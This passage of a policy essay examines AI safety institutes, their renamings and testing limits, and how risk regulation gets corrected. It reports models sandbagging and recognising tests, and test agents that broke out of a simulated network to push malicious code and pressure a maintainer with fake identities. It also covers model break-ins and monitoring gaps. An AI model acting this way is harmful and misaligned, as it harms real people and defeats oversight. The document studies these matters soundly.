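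The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says the institute's first task was to set up ways of testing powerful new models before they launched. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two reasons for a state body. Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, so outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret national security knowledge that only governments had.

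The institutes' theory of risk resembled the one in the companies' first safety frameworks. Before release, testers would examine a finished model for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, cyber attacks and acting outside human control. This was practical because thousands of products may use the same model, and testing it once takes less work than inspecting every product.

The original plan was broader than this theory and included studying privacy, discrimination, bias and trust in institutions, partly by looking at how people used models after release. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute hired Christopher Summerfield to lead its work on effects on society. He later compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language experiments. Ministers admitted that tests might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities. The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility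 for a decision to release it.

The institutes relied on companies to give them access to models voluntarily. At Bletchley, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. In August 2024 the American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. These arrangements let governments start testing without waiting for legislation, but a company could still withhold a model or release it before testing was finished.

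### Three new names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and created a team to study criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although bias had been one of its founding subjects. Freedom of speech had not been among its listed priorities, so ruling it out probably stopped very little work.

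In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained the change by saying that the new name matched what the public expected, that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, and that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over 18 months. Only the last reason is evidence about risk. It supports more work on security, but it doesn't show that bias had become less harmful, so dropping bias was a change of priorities rather than a correction in the sense used here. AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the institute's closer ties with defence, warning that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

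The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", but he cited no new finding about AI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That seems right about the testing, but the centre was now to focus on "demonstrable risks", and Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control. If the centre studies only risks that have already been demonstrated, it will learn little about new ones.

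In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the institutes' international network had also dropped "safety" from its name. The network had launched with ten members in November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

| | British institute | American institute | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
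| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Stopped | Focus on bias | Nothing named | Nothing named |
| Started | Research on criminal misuse | Assessing rivals' models and opposing "burdensome" foreign rules | British coordination |
| Carried on | Work on weapons and cyber attacks | Voluntary tests for similar dangers | Sharing methods |
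| Main reasons given | Public expectations, security and growth | Innovation and an end to "censorship" | Evolving priorities and the pace of AI |

### The American centre in 2026

President Trump has since ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some of its work has continued through both changes of name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, under a partnership announced in February 2025. Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models usually answered even when they recognised that an answer might help someone do harm.

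The centre has also returned to the subject that Lutnick's list left out. In October 2026 it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the work to a White House plan of July 2025 and a workshop in May 2026. The work therefore began before the July 2026 break-ins, which made the need for it much clearer.

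Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found in November that the US centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside researchers cannot check secret tests or learn from their mistakes, though the tests can still inform officials.

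Ministers and officials could redirect both institutes by announcement because no statute set their duties. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. That would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but Congress would have to vote again to change any duties written into the law.

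### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends partly on how much effort the testers put in. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 2 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a model has a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 18 per cent over ten attempts and 87 per cent over a hundred. Better instructions or tools can raise the chance further. A model's failure in a test therefore shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions, and a determined attacker may try for longer than the testers did.

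The founders of the British institute had expected testers to underestimate models' abilities, and listed the problem as a subject for research. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the network's first guidance on good practice, under which evaluators should keep refining how they draw out a model's abilities and record the settings that make one test comparable with another. Experience has changed the institutes' methods in this respect.

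The institutes have made less progress with models that recognise a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this might hide an ability or behave unusually well during a test. In 2025 AISI researchers and colleagues ran a game in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell which models were underperforming. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

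Making tests more realistic is one answer to both problems. AISI gave some models open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyber attacks, to measure the most the models could do. Other testers commonly did the same.

### The unsanctioned actions of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, reports that in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

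Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and most were part of one sustained effort. One agent also left material online that later agents used, so the runs were not independent. A badly written task had led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not succeed without going outside the test. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

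AISI could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. If they did, the findings are better evidence of how models behave in artificial settings than of what they would knowingly do to real people. But the agents' beliefs would have made little difference to the person receiving the messages.

The institute attributed part of the failure to its earlier judgement about risk. It had considered open internet access acceptable for less capable models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people because it had not thought the instruction necessary. It also lacked real-time monitoring designed for this kind of test. The actions began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not detect unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs within about an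 hour.

This looks more like a slow review than lock-in. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only four days before the first of these actions, which left little time to redesign a test. AISI then announced corrections within weeks. Testers must now justify giving a model internet access, and the institute is adding real-time monitoring and checks that its tasks can be solved as intended. It is also searching past tests for behaviour it may have missed.

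AISI also concluded that agents can do harm before release, as the companies' own incidents had suggested. But however well it designs its tests, the institute still depends on companies to let it examine the models they use internally.

### Testing a model or its use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to develop as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A polite email asking someone to open a link could be marketing or fraud, depending on where the link leads. The model that writes the email may have no information about the destination, so testing the model alone cannot determine whether its help is dangerous.

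Other critics think governments should start from the harm and work back to everything that contributes to it. For sexual images of children, they might examine the training data and the websites that spread the images as well as the model. Short test questions may also miss dangers that develop through use, for example when a distressed person talks to a chatbot for weeks and its safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer.

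The August findings partly support these critics. The outcome depended on the model, but also on the internet connection, the wording of the task, the lack of monitoring and a careful human reviewer. Singapore's institute has since written about testing whole AI systems in conditions closer to real use. This answers only part of the objection, because testers cannot reproduce every workplace or user.

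The case for testing models is strongest where the harm could be severe and sudden. Waiting to see how people use a model that can help make a weapon would be reckless. Only governments can run some of the necessary tests, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to study them all in advance. AISI says the July behaviour is exactly what it exists to uncover. The claim is fair, although the institute discovered the behaviour through a security alert rather than through the results the test was designed to measure.

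### The evidence dilemma

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to commission the review that became the International AI Safety Report. Britain appointed Bengio to chair it and had the institute run the secretariat. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but those that wait for stronger evidence may act too late. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which is about control over a technology, this one is about how much evidence to require before using that control.

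A simple calculation shows why disagreement among experts matters so much here. Suppose early action costs C, and there is a probability p that the risk is real. If it is, waiting causes extra damage of L. Early action has the lower expected cost when:

pL > C

If acting early costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the risk is real is above 2 per cent. (All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the action works.) If one group of experts puts the probability at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, they will recommend opposite policies even though both think the risk is unlikely to be real. Better evidence would help, but the damage may come first if the evidence takes several years to collect.

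The 2026 edition, published that February, left such disputes open. Bengio and his colleagues thought AI progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate sharply up to 2030. On employment, they reported that some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost, while others expect lasting falls in jobs and wages. On loss of control, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas, and they reported that experts differ widely on how likely it is. Reporting these disagreements is more honest than forcing a consensus, although officials still have to decide how much weight to give each view. Bengio's group had also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because it thought AI was changing too quickly for an annual report.

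## Why some theories were corrected and others were not

Governments that act before good evidence arrives will sometimes act on a mistaken theory of risk. Such mistakes have lasted from a few years to half a century. The last column of the table below gives the years from when an institution adopted its theory to the first change based on evidence. The number in brackets starts from when good contrary evidence became available, which is fairer because nobody can correct a theory before there is a reason to doubt it.

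| Case | First theory | Who held the evidence | Legal rank | Who paid for error | What triggered change | Years to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Reassurance | The industry, until 1965 | No federal limit until 1973 | The public, especially children | Independent measurements, a new law and a lawsuit | 48 (8) |
| Radiation | Alarm | Publicly funded researchers | Regulation | Plant owners if too strict, workers if too loose | A president's order, leading to a proposed rule | No correction |
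| Reactor accidents | Alarm about large breaks, reassurance about small leaks | The regulator and a manufacturer | Regulation | The plant's owner and neighbours | The accident of 1979 | 13 (5) |
| Recombinant DNA | Alarm | Scientists and the NIH | Guideline | Scientists, in lost time | Expert meetings and tests | 4 (4) |
| Modified crops | Alarm | Public research bodies and companies | Statute | Plant breeders | A court ruling and worries about competitiveness | 36 (16), in part |
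| AI research community | Alarm | Nobody at first, later the companies | None | Nobody yet | Language models | Gradual |
| Company safety frameworks | Alarm about release, reassurance about testing | The companies | Company policy | Organisations that models broke into | The break-ins of July 2026 | 3 (under 1) |
| EU AI Act | Alarm about uses, reassurance about models | The companies | Draft statute | Nobody, as it was not yet law | ChatGPT | 3 (1) |
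| AI institutes | Alarm about release, reassurance about testing | The companies and the institutes | Government policy | People whom agents targeted | The British institute's own incident | 3 (under 1) |

Some of these numbers depend on judgement. The count for leaded petrol starts with the 1925 conference, and the bracketed number starts with Clair Patterson's 1965 paper. For reactors, the count starts in 1966, when regulators began to rely on emergency cooling, and the bracketed number starts with the 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study. The figures for modified crops apply only to gene-edited plants, and the bracketed number starts with the Commission's 2010 research review. The figures for the AI Act apply to its chapter on general-purpose models, since nobody has yet changed the compute threshold.

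Whether a theory was alarming or reassuring seems to make little difference. The two that lasted longest were a false reassurance about lead and a rule on crops that was probably too strict.

### The trouble with famous cases

Most of the older cases are well known because somebody made a mistake. Few people write the history of a theory that an agency corrected in its second year, or of one that lasted because it was right. The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how often institutions become locked into a theory.

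A similar problem affected the common belief that Europe regulates risk more cautiously than the United States. Modified crops are often cited as an example, but Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2005) drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and found only a slight difference overall.

The short times for AI are also partly an artefact, because a company framework from 2023 cannot have taken more than three years to correct by 2026. Any AI theory that will take thirty years to correct has no number in the last column yet, just as leaded petrol would have had none in a 1928 version of this table.

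### Legal rank

Recombinant DNA and modified crops fit the idea that legal rank decides how fast a theory changes, with guidelines changing quickly and statutes slowly. Both sets of rules began with alarm about the same technique. The NIH could relax its guidelines without asking Congress and did so within about four years of the first warning, while Europe needed a new law and took 36 years. This pair is the closest the table comes to a controlled comparison, although the difference may also reflect that people care more about what is in their food than about bacteria in a laboratory.

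Leaded petrol is an exception to this pattern. No federal rule protected Robert Kehoe's theory for most of the time it prevailed, and the lack of a law kept it in place longer than Europe's directives kept the theories behind them.

The EU AI Act is harder to classify. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, argues that lawmakers could redesign it after ChatGPT only because they had not yet adopted it, and that it would otherwise have remained based on the idea of intended use. That is plausible, but the amending law of July 2026 took less than a year from proposal to entry into force. European statutes can change quickly when enough powerful people want them to, but this does not mean they change when the evidence does.

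### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause is a better test of legal rank because it left regulators almost no discretion. Congress added it to American food law in 1958 and passed a nearly identical provision for colour additives in 1960. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. This was a defensible theory of risk in 1958, when nobody could reliably calculate a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer.

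Chemists then became much better at detecting traces. Michigan State University notes that laboratories can now find one part per trillion (a millionth of one part per million) with relative ease, which lawmakers in 1958 almost certainly did not have in mind. Better instruments reveal pesticide residues and impurities that would once have gone unnoticed, though they don't change how the clause applies to a dye that a manufacturer adds on purpose. The clause therefore became stricter in practice as instruments improved, without any new evidence that the traces did harm.

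Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts did not allow it. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected an exemption for a dye whose cancer risk the FDA put at one in 19 billion at worst. In 1992 another court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's exemption for pesticides.

Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act, which became law on 3 August 1996. It removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, put them under a single safety standard. It also added an extra margin of safety for children, so it did not only relax the rules. Many newspapers announced that the clause was dead. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, disputed this and argued that the old law had in effect already let regulators permit some cancer-causing pesticides.

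The clause still applied to additives and dyes. On 15 January 2025, the FDA announced that it was revoking its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in food and medicines, "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). Two studies had found cancer in male rats exposed to high levels of the dye. The FDA also said that the dye causes cancer in these rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans. Drug makers have until 18 January 2028 to reformulate their products.

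The FDA accepted that the rat evidence did not apply to people and still had to ban Red No. 3, which strongly supports the legal-rank explanation. But the agency had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 because of the cancer findings, then left it in food for another 35 years. A 2022 petition raised the question again, so even an absolute rule depended on somebody asking the agency to apply it. Congress could also revise the clause once following it had become expensive enough, as it did in the 1996 Act.

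### Independent evidence

Leaded petrol is the best example of independent evidence leading to a correction. Ethyl and its scientists dominated American research on lead for forty years, until Patterson, who had no stake in the product, measured how far lead in the environment had risen above its natural level, which they had not done.

Independent evidence was neither sufficient nor necessary for correcting a theory of risk. Europe had not changed its rules for transgenic crops ten years after the US National Academies' reassuring review. The theory of risk for recombinant DNA was corrected even though scientists with an interest in relaxing the rules planned and ran the tests.

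It may matter more whether a study could have produced an unwelcome result. The polyoma tests on mice could have, but Kehoe's comparisons could not, even if an independent laboratory had repeated them.

### A visible accident

The accident at Three Mile Island changed reactor safety within months, after a major risk study and a near miss at Davis-Besse had not. The break-ins of July 2026 had a similar effect on OpenAI.

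The deaths at the tetraethyl lead plants in 1924 were just as visible, but they did not overturn the theory that street exposure was harmless, because the dead men had handled the concentrated liquid. An accident tends to correct only the part of a theory that it plainly contradicts, and no accident could have revealed the loss of a few IQ points across a population. The theory of risk for recombinant DNA was corrected without an accident.

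Waiting for accidents is also a poor way to correct a theory of risk when the hazard is severe. It worked for reactors partly because the containment at Three Mile Island held, so people could study the accident afterward.

### Scheduled review

The NIH guidelines, which the agency had to review every year, are the best evidence that scheduled reviews help institutions correct their theories. Reactor safety does not fit this pattern, since the NRC and the industry made their most urgent changes after 1979 without any timetable. The EU AI Act has an unusually detailed set of reviews, but its most important correction came before any of those reviews existed.

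A schedule also does little if the reviewers can decline to act. Schrepel points out in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that the Act says the Commission "may" propose changes when technology or risks change, but does not require it to.

Whether an error is corrected may depend as much on who it harms as on the other four factors. Scientists knew they were losing time to the DNA guidelines and could argue their case before the committee that wrote them. Lead made some children slower to learn, but they did not know it had harmed them, and nobody represented them in 1925. Seed companies, however, knew what Europe's rules cost them and still waited decades for a correction. Many voters who opposed modified crops lost little by doing so, and their governments had enough votes to block approvals.

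### How rare planned adaptation is

The NIH guidelines were an example of planned adaptation. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for other examples in American government. They collected 32 schemes that had reportedly led agencies to re-examine their rules, 19 of them run by health, safety or environmental agencies. They counted a scheme as planned adaptation only if the agency had committed in advance to reconsider the rule from scratch and had also made a systematic effort to gather new evidence.

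Five schemes, about one in six, passed. More than half failed an earlier test because McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had led to real changes in the rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. The Federal Aviation Administration had planned to ask the public to name its three worst rules, but McCray and colleagues found no sign that it ever did.

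Some other schemes changed rules without studying their effects, which McCray and colleagues call "changing without learning". The road safety agency published a series of studies on how past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to revise a rule.

The five that passed covered air pollution, aviation, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. The air pollution programme was the most developed. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for major pollutants every five years, a requirement added at the last minute. Agency scientists summarise the research and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials decide whether to change the standard.

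The process worked well for fine particles. Early rules covered total suspended particles, mainly because people worried about visible smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the agency moved to regulating particles under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5. Congress also funded more research, and an outside panel of scientists directed it at the gaps that mattered for the coming reviews. But the agency often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after somebody sued.

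In aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine accidents and does not answer to the agency that certifies aircraft. Congress separated the two in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused officials of resisting the board's advice. By the time of the survey, the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had carried out over 80 per cent of them.

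In all five schemes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided on the rule. Outsiders had usually imposed planned adaptation where it existed. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Officials may also worry that frequent changes make them look weak, and companies may prefer a bad but stable rule to changes that upset their plans.

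The survey was informal and covered only the United States, so its rate of one in six is not reliable. It did not include the NIH guidelines, which would probably have passed. It is still good evidence that agencies promise reviews much more often than they complete them.

Planned adaptation also gives researchers and funders a reason to study whether a decision was right, because it sets a date for reopening the decision. They have little reason to do so if everybody treats the decision as final. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that applied the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

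### Expiry dates and reviews after the fact

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. Colorado adopted the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and most other states followed. About a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time.

A sunset clause forces a decision but does not produce evidence to base it on. It also favours whoever would benefit from having no rule. Letting a rule lapse may be harmless if the theory behind it was too alarmist, but if the theory was right, people lose their protection because lawmakers were busy or divided. Other rules may also depend on the one that lapses, as with the Department of Energy's radiation regulation.

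In a retrospective review, an agency checks whether an existing rule has worked, with no threat of ending it. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered such reviews in some form. McCray and colleagues found a public account of the results only for Bush's 90-day review of 1992. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on both Reagan's and Bush's reforms, later had difficulty identifying specific changes that resulted from that review. In a later exercise, the public nominated 71 rules for reconsideration, and the White House budget office put 23 in its top category. The office had apparently abandoned the effort by 2004.

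### The proposals of 2026

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a paper published in September 2026 by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. It treats extreme risks separately and recommends working through scenarios in advance, since a regulator cannot learn from a disaster that nobody survives. It also warns that companies may find ways around a rule, so regulators should plan for harms the rule fails to prevent.

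Schrepel compared eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen criteria, such as whether regulators must collect data and who can start a revision. Nearly all the laws schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Only one, on online platforms, requires anything close to real-time monitoring. Only the Commission can start a formal revision of any of the eight. The AI Act does better than most because it created bodies that can recommend changes. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) adds that the Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision.

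Schrepel wants national authorities and other bodies to be able to trigger a review too. He would keep basic principles in the law and let officials update technical details such as compute thresholds. This division seems sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as a detail. The compute threshold, for example, is a single number, yet it determines which companies have the heaviest duties.

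### Waiting for evidence

All these remedies assume that evidence will arrive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues mainly that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court.

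Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it and often require records or reports. Weak evidence is a reason to introduce reporting sooner, even if it may also be a reason to delay a ban. They list 15 measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, and Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute. California has since required large developers to report serious incidents.

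A calculation shows why reporting can be worthwhile when stronger action is not. In the earlier example, action cost £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage if the risk was real, so it would not be worthwhile at a probability of 1 per cent. Now suppose a reporting duty costs £50 million and gives a 50 per cent chance of discovering a real risk in time to act. Its expected benefit is:

0.01 × 0.5 × (£50 billion − £1 billion) = £245 million

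This is nearly five times the cost of reporting. But the reports have to be reasonably accurate. If they also caused a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the risk was not real, needless action would cost £198 million on average (0.99 × 0.2 × £1 billion). The benefit would fall to £47 million, slightly less than the reporting costs. (All these figures are invented.)

Supporters of a high standard of evidence have a reasonable reply. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for that standard only where a policy is "highly committal", and they support incident reporting themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen people who signed that argument had undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties are a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

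Casper and colleagues also describe their measures as neutral between theories of risk, which is only partly true. A duty to register models trained with more than a certain amount of compute rests on the assumption that danger increases with compute. California's law requires companies to describe capability thresholds, so it will produce more evidence about those than about a gradual loss of human influence. Process rules are still easier to defend than bans when evidence is thin, but they direct more attention to some dangers than to others.

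Delaying regulation also has drawbacks. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that declining to regulate is itself a decision, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. They reject the idea that governments have only one chance to get the rules right, but concede that hard-won rules tend to persist even when the evidence changes.

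### Capture and weak promises

The other main objection is that a rule designed for easy revision is also easy to weaken. Regulated companies can afford to attend every review, while the people the rule protects may not know that one is taking place. This can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Schrepel accepts that consulting with companies creates this risk, and that rules which can change at any time threaten legal certainty, because people need to know what the law requires of them.

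Several of the changes in 2026 support the objection. The NRC proposed dropping ALARA, the EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI, and Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. Each change weakened a rule with little or no new evidence that the risk was smaller.

One reply is that rigid rules have their own failures, such as the ban on Red No. 3. A strict promise to pause can also discourage a company from reporting what its tests find.

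Separating evidence from decisions is a more useful reply because it reduces the danger without making the rule permanent. If an independent panel publishes its assessment first, officials can still weaken a rule for commercial reasons, but everyone can see that the evidence did not support the change. This safeguard is limited because officials can ignore the panel or cut its funding. It also does not make it harder for a company to abandon a promise to pause. To make that harder, a company could let its executives tighten the policy freely but require an outside body's consent to loosen it. Anthropic's policy had no such requirement in February 2026.

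### What is different about AI

AI changes faster than these review systems were designed to handle. The research programme on fine particles took ten years, and the particles did not change while scientists studied them. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a compute threshold could be far out of date before a study that long was finished.

Reviews triggered by events may suit AI better than reviews held on fixed dates. A law could, for example, take effect only once models met conditions set in advance. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, doubts that this would work, because companies would have to guess what a vague condition meant and would be tempted to manipulate the test for a precise one. Politicians also get little credit for a law with no immediate effect. Anthropic's difficulty in deciding whether its models had crossed a threshold supports his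 point about measurement. An accident board avoids part of this problem, since investigators usually agree more easily that a break-in has happened than that a model has become dangerous.

But investigators would need access to unreleased models. Patterson could measure lead in seawater and snow without Ethyl's permission, whereas outsiders can measure what an unreleased model does inside a company only if the company cooperates or the law requires it to. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment are an early attempt to obtain such evidence by law.

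Companies can revise their policies very quickly in response to that evidence, as OpenAI did in August. However, the people who can revise a policy in a month also decide which evidence outsiders see, and they bear much of the loss if the evidence justifies a pause. The NIH's scientists were in a similar position in 1978, but anyone could propose a change to their guidelines, and the committee had to discuss the proposal in public.
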